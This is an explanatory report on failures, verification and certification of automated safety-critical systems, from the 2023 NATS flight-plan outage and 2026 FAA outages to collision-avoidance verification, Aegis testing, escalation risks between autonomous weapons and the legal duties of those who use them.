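On a public holiday in August 2023, the NATS computer that processes flight plans for UK airspace received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Within about 20 seconds, the computer and its backup had shut themselves down. An independent panel explained why in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

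The flight plan itself was valid. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had converted it to a standard format and added extra waypoints, the named points that define a route. The NATS software then had to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace:

1. It identified the entry point, a waypoint called APSOV.
2. It looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them.
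3. It reached DVL, the code for Deauville in France. Eurocontrol had added Deauville too, but the original plan also contained a DVL, which stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. It accepted DVL, which produced a flight that left UK airspace long before entering it.

The software could not process this route, so it raised an error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and also disconnected itself.

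More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another one. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicates, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that part of the logic when writing the program. The omission went unnoticed through more than 15 million flight plans because it mattered only when a route combined several unusual features.

### Why both computers stopped

A missing flight plan delays an aircraft, but a wrong one can mislead the controller keeping aircraft apart. NATS told the panel that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, so skipping this plan might have let other bad data through. The software also could not pass the plan to a person, because the error had interrupted the checks that would have removed it from the queue. Shutting down the system set off an alarm and brought in an engineer.

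The Civil Aviation Authority's panel still thought the software should have been designed to isolate the faulty flight plan. This is compatible with NATS's defence, because stopping was the safest response available to the software as built, but better software could have responded just as safely while delaying only one flight.

The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. Having a separate backup protects well against a broken part. If each computer were down for one hour in 10,000, for unrelated reasons, both would be down together for only one hour in 100 million. But an input that stops one copy of a program will stop an identical copy every time, which engineers call a common-mode failure. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but considered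 this too expensive for flight plans. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received a plan that had just stopped the main computer.

### What people could do by hand

The computer typically handled 700 to 800 flight plans an hour at busy times, while staff with seven terminals could enter about 60 an hour. Each hour of the failure therefore left more than ten hours of typing. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills is less relevant here, because the staff knew how to enter a plan but there were far too few of them.

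Controllers could keep working at first because their system stores flight data for the next four hours. That data soon goes out of date as aircraft change speed, route or altitude, so staff spent most of their time updating flights already in the air. NATS estimated that after about two hours there would be too many changes to enter by hand, however much data the system had stored, so it asked Eurocontrol to limit departures.

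| Local time | Event | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops | No limit |
| 11:00 | Restrictions begin | 360 |
| 12:20 | NATS tightens the limit | 60 |
| 13:00 | NATS tightens it again | 30 |
| 14:32 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS starts to ease the limit | Rising |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last restrictions | No limit |

The repair took six hours, partly because the engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. Whenever the engineers reconnected the computer, the message system sent it the same flight plan, and it shut down again. They contacted the manufacturer after more than four hours, and it found the solution in about 30 minutes.

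Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure, and NATS says about 75% of planned flights still operated. But the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who were delayed by over three hours. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

NATS calculated that doing 80% of the computer's work by hand would take about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year. The panel agreed that neither cost nor safety justified this. The cost argument is not decisive, because the extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one failure of this size every seven to nine years. The safety argument is stronger, because hundreds of people typing flight plans under pressure would make mistakes, and the computer had shut down to keep wrong data away from controllers.

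### Two American outages in 2026

On 20 September 2026, a telecommunications circuit at the air traffic facility in Philadelphia began producing error messages. The FAA switched to a backup fibre line so its contractor, L3Harris, could look for the fault. The next day, a New Jersey Transit contractor accidentally cut the backup, according to The Straits Times' *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup*. NPR and other outlets had initially reported that an Amtrak crew cut the line and that the FAA discovered the cut only when it tried to switch lines.

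The outage delayed or cancelled about 9,500 flights. Newark had no arriving commercial flights for about eight hours, according to Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across America*. Unlike the two British computers, the two lines failed for unrelated reasons. But the FAA later said the network was already running on its backup, with no further backup available.

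A larger failure followed on 13 November, when the FAA stopped departures nationwide for about four hours. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that a technician was installing a router in Arkansas without knowing the main fibre line was defective. The installation flooded a backup copper line with traffic, and older equipment became unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The disruption spread to 17 of the 22 regional control centres. Some radio and radar kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

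The FAA launched SMART, its new traffic-management software, on the day of the September outage and extended it to all 22 centres three days before the November one. The timing appears to be a coincidence. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said there was no evidence of AI-related issues in the November failure, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026).

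### Why a ship can't slow things down

Air traffic managers can reduce traffic to what people can handle. During the US government shutdown in November 2025, when 20 to 40% of controllers were absent, the FAA began cutting flights at 40 large airports, starting at 4% and moving towards 10%, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026). Aircraft that have not taken off can wait safely at the gate, so controllers have to handle only those already flying, and fewer remain as they land. The fallback therefore needs enough radio, radar and staff to land those aircraft, which is less than a normal day requires.

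A ship under attack has no such control, because the attacker decides how many missiles to fire and when. In the earlier example with Mach 0.9 missiles arriving together, a crew could engage twelve with Aegis in its automatic setting. If the automation failed, the crew could engage only one of them by hand.

A warship has no safe way to stop its automation either. If Aegis shut down whenever its data conflicted, the ship would be undefended when an attacker was trying to confuse it. If it carried on, it might fire at an airliner. A captain can reduce the load only beforehand, by staying out of range or sharing the defence with other ships and fighters. The Phalanx gun has its own radars and computer, so a software fault in Aegis need not stop it. The British flight-plan system lacked this kind of independent backup.

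### When two systems react to each other

TCAS II computers coordinate with each other by radio, but opposing navies' systems exchange no information, and each navy keeps its firing rules secret. Even ships on the same side can lose the links they use to tell friend from foe, as Gettysburg did.

In *Army of None*, Scharre argued that automated forces could escalate a clash before any leader understood what was happening, often called a "flash war". He compared this with the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. US regulators later found that a large fund had used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion when traders were already nervous. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and resold them to one another within moments. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Prices fell sharply, and at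 one point the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused futures trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices soon recovered most of the loss. Regulators later added pauses for individual shares. Scharre argues that nobody can halt both sides in a war the way an exchange can halt all its traders at once.

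An invented encounter between two uncrewed patrol boats, one Red and one Blue, shows how this could happen at sea:

| Seconds | Event | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red's boat points its targeting radar at Blue's | Identify any unknown vessel |
| 2 | Blue's boat jams the radar and moves closer | Jam a targeting radar and find its source |
| 5 | Red's boat fires | Fire at any vessel that jams and approaches |
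| 8 | Blue's boat fires back | Return fire |

Each rule seems reasonable by itself. Blue could test its boats for years without seeing this sequence, because it depends on Red's rules. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems in combat with each other, which may each pass their own tests and still contribute to a catastrophe once deployed together. A supervisor with a veto would have two or three seconds between steps, less time than most people in the driving experiments needed to make a simple choice.

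The comparison with the stock market is weaker when the two sides are far apart. A trading program can respond in thousandths of a second, but a missile flying at Mach 0.9 takes about six minutes to cover 60 nautical miles. Two fleets that far apart would have minutes between exchanges of fire, long enough for a commander to order a halt, though perhaps not to find out who fired first. The danger of an exchange that no one can interrupt is greatest where uncrewed boats and aircraft operate close together.

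Speed can also influence leaders who still make every decision themselves. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Scharre wrote with Michael Horowitz and Alexander Velez-Green, argues that a country afraid of losing a conventional war quickly may be tempted to turn to nuclear weapons sooner. The paper also argues that automation could have the opposite effect by making military communications harder to disrupt, because leaders who trust that they can still give orders later have less reason to act at once.

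### RAND's wargame

The research organisation RAND ran a wargame, an exercise in which people play the two sides of an imagined conflict, for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China was the leading power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the work, said in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

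Wong said the machines in the game escalated in ways people had not expected and could not manage. The team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much, but the fighting eventually killed people in the scenario, and the game became much more tense.

Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to show resolve. This is dangerous because a government that has switched to automatic fire as a threat may look weak if it switches back. The RAND team expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A system following a simple rule may detect only that someone has fired, when an officer might recognise a shot across the bow as a warning.

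The game shows a way escalation could happen but not how likely it is. The weapons existed only in the scenario, so their behaviour depended on the designers' assumptions and the players' choices. RAND described the report as exploratory and recommended more games. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses the same fear of flash wars but finds that human decisions remain central in a crisis.

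Some newer games replace the human players with AI. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and they say nobody yet knows what causes such players to escalate. Their study concerns AI acting as a national leader, not a gun or missile system that reacts within seconds.

### Can a purely defensive system escalate?

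The best reason to doubt a flash war is that today's automatic naval weapons mainly shoot down incoming missiles. CNAS's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes Aegis as an example. If two warships each shoot only at weapons coming towards them, neither fires anything that would trigger the other's system, so the chain of automatic reactions ends after one step.

This argument holds only if the incoming object is a weapon. If the system mistakenly shoots down a patrol aircraft, it kills the crew, and their government may retaliate, though it would take hours rather than seconds to decide. The argument also doesn't cover rules for jamming or returning fire, like those of the two patrol boats, or drones that search for targets themselves. It is much more convincing for a Phalanx than for a fleet of armed uncrewed boats.

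There is no publicly documented case of opposing automatic systems escalating a clash by themselves. The past accidents RAND cites involved friendly or civilian targets. Two of the accidents described earlier involved interactions between systems on the same side. Jarrett's Phalanx fired at Missouri's chaff, and interference between radars made a false missile appear as a target for Patriot. Those forces could have compared their equipment beforehand, yet the interactions still surprised them. Opponents who keep their systems secret from each other have even more reason to expect such surprises.

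### Rules at sea and hotlines

Navies can agree to avoid actions that might trigger a response. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary code that Pacific navies including those of China and the United States adopted in 2014, also advises against pointing fire-control radars at other ships. In the example of the patrol boats, following that advice would have prevented the first step.

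Many existing rules were written for vessels with people on board. They may require a ship to keep a lookout, or apply only to vessels with crews. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tested possible new rules in a wargame about large numbers of American and Chinese drones in the South China Sea. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused. Shugart said the United States would give up little by doing so, since it would probably program its drones that way anyway, and at least one side would then behave predictably. This would remove some of the ways an encounter could go wrong, though a Chinese drone could still behave dangerously.

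A hotline call between defence ministries takes minutes to arrange at best, so it can't interrupt the eight seconds between the patrol boats. But it can let one government tell the other that the shots were a mistake before either decides what to do next. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. It is unclear whether the channel would cover a clash between automated weapons.

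A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon said China had declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

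## How is a system approved when no one can check each decision?

Supervisors can't reliably catch a fast system's mistakes as it makes them, so regulators and navies have to judge the system before anyone relies on it. The FAA approves the TCAS software rather than each advisory, based on how engineers built it and how it performs in simulation, and then monitors the results in service. It has to estimate how often the advisories will be wrong, and in what conditions.

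Testing alone can't estimate the rate of the rarest failures. Regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for N hours without failing, its true failure rate is below about 3/N per hour, with 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion this way would take 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years on one computer. Regulators therefore also examine how the engineers developed the system.

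### Software assurance

DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011, describes the evidence regulators accept for airborne software. The amount of evidence depends on the worst thing a failure could cause:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision |
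| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The collision avoidance software in TCAS II is at level B. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This exposes missing functions and code that no requirement calls for. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with ten yes-or-no conditions, 11 well-chosen tests can be enough, which makes testing practical but leaves most of the possible combinations untested.

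DO-178C provides evidence that software does what its requirements specify, but it can't establish that the requirements are right. TCAS II version 7.0 failed to reverse some advisories because the specified logic was flawed, so a manufacturer that implemented the logic perfectly would have reproduced the flaw.

### The risk ratio

To find out whether the logic itself is good, engineers simulate encounters. They use radar recordings to build a statistical model of how aircraft approach each other, and draw millions of encounters from it. The computer flies each encounter twice, once with the collision avoidance system and once without, and counts near midair collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main result is the risk ratio:

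risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system / probability without it

Suppose a simulation of 1 million encounters gives these invented results:

| | Near collisions |
|---|---|
| Without the system | 2,000 |
| With the system, not prevented | 150 |
| With the system, caused by its advice | 50 |

The risk ratio is (150 + 50)/2,000 = 0.10, so the system removes 90% of the risk. But it also causes 50 near collisions between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Designers track these separately because a change that lowers the total can still cause more of them.

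The simulation has to be large because near collisions are rare. A count of 200 near collisions typically varies by about 14 through chance alone, which is tolerable. With only 10,000 simulated encounters, engineers would expect two near collisions with the system in use and could easily get none or five.

Simulating more encounters does not correct a wrong assumption about how crews respond. If the ratio of 0.10 is based on every crew following the advice, but 20% of crews ignore it, the true ratio is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. Most of the remaining risk comes from the crews who don't respond. Designers also have to simulate slow and weak responses, which were common in the Boston data.

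The ratio is also an average over all the encounters in the model, so a system can have an excellent ratio nationally and give no help on one badly placed helicopter route. Because the ratio compares two probabilities, it stays the same if traffic doubles and aircraft meet far more often, even though there would be more collisions.

### Monitoring in service

Once a system is in service, researchers can compare its performance with the simulation. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft transmits a message that suitable ground radars can record along with the aircraft's path. Researchers can then see whether the advice was appropriate and how the pilots responded.

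Recordings don't show why a pilot ignored an advisory, so aviation also relies on people to report incidents. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US pilots, controllers and others. The FAA, which is the regulator, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The reports can reveal a confusing phrase or procedure before it causes an accident. Nobody can calculate an error rate from them, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

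Removing a fault also takes much longer than finding it, and monitoring protects people only if someone has to act on the results. The corrected TCAS logic, version 7.1, came out in 2008, six years after the Überlingen collision, and European rules gave existing airliners until December 2015 to install it. The FAA had data on thousands of cases near Reagan National Airport in Washington in which an airliner and a helicopter passed within a nautical mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart in height, but it did not move the helicopter route before the 2025 collision.

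### What Jeannin and colleagues proved about ACAS X

A mathematical proof can cover every encounter that meets its assumptions, while a simulation covers only a sample. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Khalil Ghorbal and colleagues attempted such a proof for ACAS X, which chooses its advice from precomputed tables.

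The researchers treated the near-collision zone as a flat cylinder around the other aircraft. They assumed the other aircraft keeps flying straight at a constant speed, and that the pilot follows each advisory with at least a certain vertical acceleration. For each advisory, they derived formulas for the safe region, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will never enter the cylinder. They verified the formulas with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, then compared the safe regions with the advice in a development version of ACAS X.

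A simplified example shows how advice can fail this test. Two airliners are flying level toward each other, one 200 feet above the other. Fifteen seconds before they meet, the lower crew receives an instruction to climb. If they respond after 5 seconds and climb at 1,500 feet a minute, as TCAS assumes, they gain about 211 feet before the aircraft meet. That puts them about 11 feet above the other aircraft, when staying level would have kept them 200 feet below it. The same instruction would have been safe with 19 seconds left, because the crew would have had time to pass more than 100 feet above.

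Jeannin and colleagues found states in which the ACAS X table's advice lay outside the safe region. These counterexamples matter because they occur even when the other aircraft flies straight and the pilot follows the system's advice.

Some of these conflicts between the theorem and the table may be less serious than they look, because ACAS X can correct its advice later in the encounter. The researchers therefore extended the proof to cases where the first advisory is not safe by itself but a later one can prevent a near collision. They still found conflicts. They proved which advice is safe under their assumptions, but not that ACAS X always gives it. The theorem also does not cover cases where the other aircraft turns, climbs or descends unexpectedly, which is the uncertainty ACAS X was designed to handle.

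### Why researchers turned the tables into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns, which requires more variables and a larger table. An early version of the table needed more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. In 2016 Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the table, which reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

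The networks introduced a new problem. Engineers can compare a network with the table at every point in the table, but nothing guarantees that the network's answers between those points are sensible.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, addressed this problem for 45 neural networks, each with 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so it is either on or off. If every unit's state is fixed, the whole network becomes a linear formula, which a computer can check exactly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, a 91-digit number, which is far too many to check one by one.

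The program Reluplex avoids trying most of these combinations. It searches for an input that breaks a safety property, such as "the network always warns of an aircraft straight ahead and approaching". It first lets some units violate the on-or-off rule, then repairs the violations one at a time, and considers a unit's two states separately only when repairs keep failing. Many units never need to be split this way. For example, a unit that computes x + 2 is always on if x is between 0 and 1. The search gives engineers either an input that breaks the property or a proof that no such input exists.

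Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, with mixed results:

- For all 42 networks they checked, Reluplex proved that an approaching aircraft straight ahead never makes "clear of conflict" the preferred advice.
- With a large vertical gap and a weak left turn already advised, one network should have either continued the turn or declared the conflict over. Reluplex found a case in which it did neither.
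- Another network should never have advised a strong turn when the vertical gap was large. Reluplex ran out of time without an answer.

This was a large advance, since earlier methods had handled networks of a few dozen units at most. But Reluplex could check only properties that someone had thought to write down. It also calculated with rounded numbers, which can in principle make a proof wrong, and it checked one piece of advice at a time without following the resulting flight.

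Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters using the same early networks. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly and an intruder that only flew straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. A network can therefore satisfy many sensible-looking properties and still fail to prevent collisions.

### Verification since then

One response is to limit how much people have to trust the network. In 2021 Mathieu Damour, Florence de Grancey and colleagues proposed a hybrid version of ACAS Xu that uses the network where they can verify that it agrees with the table, and the relevant part of the original table everywhere else. The hybrid takes more memory than a network alone.

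More recent work supports combining methods. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review that found that no single method was sufficient for systems at every level of criticality. Formal verification, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the system's design each covered only some of what certification requires.

Other work describes the conditions in which a network may operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) applied a process based on European guidance to PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that also uses neural networks for compression. It described the operating conditions in more detail than others had for the same use. This makes it clearer what verifiers need to check, but it doesn't prove that the system's advice is safe.

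Covering all those conditions is harder than describing them. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that a network's operating conditions contain no safety gaps, and suggests dividing them into small boxes and checking each one. Five variables divided into 20 intervals each produce 3.2 million boxes. Ten variables produce about 10 trillion, which would take almost four months to check at a million boxes a second.

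### What EASA and the FAA ask of machine learning

Neural networks fit poorly into DO-178C because no engineer writes the rules they follow. A requirement such as "warn of an approaching aircraft" corresponds to thousands of numbers that training has adjusted together, not to particular lines of code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes earlier work for EASA that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Once training stops, the same input still normally gives the same output, but engineers can't trace that output back to a requirement.

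EASA's answer is to demand evidence about the training as well as the finished software. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed how developers choose and label data, whether the data represent real conditions, how well the system copes with new situations, and how its operators will detect declining performance. The agency sorts AI systems into four levels, shown here with invented air traffic examples:

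| EASA level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts recordings of past flights |
| 1 | Helps a person understand or decide | Suggests an altitude to a controller |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Sends routine instructions while a controller watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Runs a sector with no controller present |

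EASA also recommends that the amount of evidence depend on how much people rely on a tool's output. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If people use the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should need qualification in proportion to the risk. Approving the output without verifying it does not count as a check. For example, managers approve recommendations from SMART, an American traffic-management system outside EASA's authority, without being able to rework the data behind them.

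Regulators are still turning these ideas into rules. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would adapt the general framework to each part of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance, open for comment until 12 August, that for the first time covered level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The industry standard for such systems, ED-324, had a target date of December 2026.

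*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on 120magl's drone-training site, reports that the 2025 proposal provides no route to approval for systems that keep learning in service and excludes AI whose failure could be catastrophic. These exclusions are limits of this framework and need not be permanent.

The FAA's non-binding *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The agency favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses before moving to more critical ones.

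The distinction matters because all the evidence described so far applies to one version of a system. If a network changes its own parameters after approval, the earlier simulations and proofs no longer apply to it. Developers can still use data from service to train a new version on the ground and submit it for approval. This is slower than learning in flight, but it lets them find a mistake before it reaches every aircraft.

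### Why navies can't test a full attack

Aviation engineers can base their simulations on recordings of millions of ordinary flights. Navies have far fewer recordings of real missile attacks, and can't safely stage an attack on a crewed ship. A target missile that flies realistically towards the ship may hit it if the defence fails, and debris may hit it even if the defence works.

Such accidents happen even in less demanding tests. In 2013 a target drone struck the US cruiser Chancellorsville, and the repairs delayed the next phase of testing by about six months.

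The US Navy uses the former destroyer Paul F. Foster, which it steers by remote control, for its most dangerous tests. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found the ship in poor condition after nearly 50 years of service. It had not been in dry dock since 2012, and workers cleaning one of its tanks with low-pressure water had blown a hole in it. Navy studies had identified five older destroyers as possible replacements, but in October 2024 the Navy Secretary ordered that they stay in service. Navy acquisition officials said they had no requirement for a test ship after fiscal 2029, but test officials expected to need one well into the next decade. GAO found no plan for replacing the Paul F. Foster.

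Even with an uncrewed ship, the Navy can't reproduce every attack. It may not have a target that imitates a particular missile, and weather or rules protecting marine mammals can restrict a test. Cost also limits the number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that a ship defeats at least 90% of raids of a certain kind, the Navy would need 29 successful tests in a row, each with several targets. It would still know little about how the ship performs against other missiles or formations, or in rougher seas.

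Simulation can cover many more cases than live firings. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, reported that in May 2025 Navy testers simulated how well Zumwalt-class destroyers would defeat missiles and aircraft, in a wider range of scenarios than the live tests had covered. But someone has to check a simulation against live firings, because if the simulated radar detects low-flying missiles a few seconds too early, thousands of runs will repeat the error.

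### What the Pentagon's test office found

For years, Aegis had neither an adequate simulation nor a suitable test ship. DOT&E wrote in *Aegis Modernization*, part of its fiscal 2014 report, that this made it impossible to assess whether a new version met its requirement for "probability of raid annihilation", the chance of destroying every missile in an attack. This requirement is demanding because one missile can cripple a ship. If a ship has a 95% chance of stopping each missile, independently of the others, it has an 81% chance of stopping all the missiles in a raid of four and a 66% chance in a raid of eight.

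The office expected a simulation for part of the task by 2020 but said there was no agreed way to validate it at close range. It also found that the completed tests were insufficient to judge the new version before the first ship deployed with it.

*Aegis Modernization Program*, an entry in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), shows a newer form of the problem in Baseline 10, the latest version of Aegis. The Navy received the first destroyer with Baseline 10 in June 2023 but expects to validate and accredit a simulation for it only in fiscal 2028. DOT&E had too little data to judge Baseline 10's effectiveness, its reliability in service or its resistance to cyberattack.

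DOT&E also judged one variant of the older Baseline 9 series not operationally suitable because of low reliability and availability. Tests continued to show unstable software and unreliable hardware in the display system and the SPY-1 radar. In March 2025, tracking exercises by the cruiser Chosin, some with another ship over a shared network, revealed problems in both Aegis and the network. Mechanical and electrical faults on the cruiser then shortened the tests.

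"Not suitable" refers to whether Aegis works when needed and whether a crew can keep it working, not to whether it hits its targets. DOT&E's assessment of that variant's effectiveness is classified, and crews defended their ships in the Red Sea with Aegis. Still, if a display fails at the wrong moment, a supervisor can lose the only evidence available.

### Software updates from the Red Sea

The Navy got data from combat that it could not get from tests. After the destroyer Carney shot down three missiles in October 2023, the Navy's centre for surface warfare tactics set up a round-the-clock watch to support ships in the region. Ships sent it an account of each engagement along with recordings from their radars and combat systems. Specialists from the Navy, Lockheed Martin and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used the data to advise crews on tactics and settings and to look for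 software fixes (Eckstein, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*, 2024).

By March 2024, some ships in the region had new software for countering drones. The Abraham Lincoln's carrier group had tried changes to Aegis before the Navy sent them to ships in combat. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who commanded the centre that led the work, said the changes had brought "a significant increase in capability" but would not describe them. The Navy has published no figures that would let outsiders check his claim.

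Combat data are realistic but uncontrolled. Nobody can repeat an attack with the old software to see whether the new version does better, and data from Houthi drones may not help against a faster or more skilful opponent. A filter tuned to detect small, slow drones could also start reporting more birds.

Fast updates also make formal test results go out of date. In March 2025, Navy testers were evaluating Baseline 9.2.1 on Chosin, and DOT&E issued an early report on Baseline 9.2.3. If testing takes years and updates take months, a test report may describe software that some ships have already replaced. Repeating every test after every change would delay useful fixes, so testers have to identify which earlier results a change could affect and repeat only those tests.

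### Should learned military systems be certified before purchase?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require certification of military AI before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. A standard document called a model card would list the tests performed, representative training data, known failures and suitable uses.

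The group argues that flaws in a learned system should be found before a military commits to it. Aegis and Patriot mostly follow rules that engineers can read, so investigators can work out afterwards why a system acted as it did. A learned system may fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data, and a sailor at the console can't fix that. Once a military has bought the system, trained crews to use it and built plans around it, correcting the design becomes expensive and politically difficult. A navy could at least use a model card to check whether software trained on data from one coast was also trained on data from another.

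One objection to a new certificate is that, without new funding, it might take money from tests at sea. GAO reported that 21 Pentagon programmes with approved test plans did not have enough money in January 2025 to carry them out. The certificate could also favour large contractors, which can afford to gather evidence before they know whether they will win a contract.

The Pentagon's leaders also see delay as a risk and want to adopt AI at "wartime speed", a phrase the group quotes from Secretary Pete Hegseth. The argument against waiting is serious for a ship already under attack. If the drone software for the Red Sea had needed a full new certificate, crews might have faced attacks without it for months longer. The argument is much weaker for a planning tool that the military could do without for another year.

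Certification before a contract is also not always possible, because many military contracts pay to develop systems that do not exist yet and so cannot be tested. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, spreads its safety measures across a system's whole life, from first concept to use in service. In one of its scenarios, faulty training data in a ship's defences could lead the ship to miss an attack or to attack something harmless.

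A military buying a finished product could reasonably require the evidence before the purchase. If the system is still in development, the contract could specify what evidence the developer must supply before the military may deploy it, with a shorter review for small changes. This would keep the military from using an untested system but not from spending heavily on one, and a navy that has already paid for a system will be under pressure to accept it.

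## What do law and policy require of those who use automatic weapons?

Tests can estimate how often an automatic weapon will be wrong, but whether a navy may use it depends on the law of armed conflict, which applies to all weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the three duties that matter most. Distinction means telling civilians from combatants and attacking only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking every feasible step to protect civilians.

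Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the most detailed treaty on these duties. Its definition of an attack includes defensive fire, so a ship's crew that shoots at an approaching aircraft must consider the same questions as one that starts a battle. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, whose rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. But most governments, including the American one, accept the three duties as customary law that also binds ships.

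### When the last human decision is to switch on

A sailor who approves each shot can apply the three duties to one target at a time, but a captain who activates Auto-Special, Aegis's fully automatic setting, has to apply them beforehand to everything that might meet the conditions while it is on.

To comply with the principle of distinction, the captain has to ask whether the conditions in a doctrine statement separate missiles from airliners and helicopters. Crews can check this, as they already do, by comparing the statement with local flight paths and running it with the weapons disabled. If harmless aircraft in the area regularly meet the conditions, the captain has a strong legal reason not to use that statement there.

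Whether automatic fire against a missile at sea is proportionate depends mostly on whether what falls could hit people. A missile has nobody on board, and in the open ocean there is usually nobody beneath it. Near a harbour, debris and stray rounds can kill people, so automatic fire may be lawful 100 miles offshore but unlawful in port. The land-based version of the Phalanx gun fires rounds that destroy themselves in the air to reduce this risk, but rounds from the ship's version keep going until they land.

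Whether a captain has taken enough precaution depends heavily on how long the automatic setting stays on. Suppose three civil aircraft pass within range each hour, and each has one chance in 100,000 of meeting the conditions for firing, perhaps because of a sensor error during an emergency descent. The chance of firing at a civil aircraft is about 1 in 133,000 if the captain uses the setting for 15 minutes during an attack, and about 1 in 46 if it stays on for 30 days. The law sets no acceptable figure, but a captain who needs the protection for 15 minutes would struggle to justify leaving the setting on for a month.

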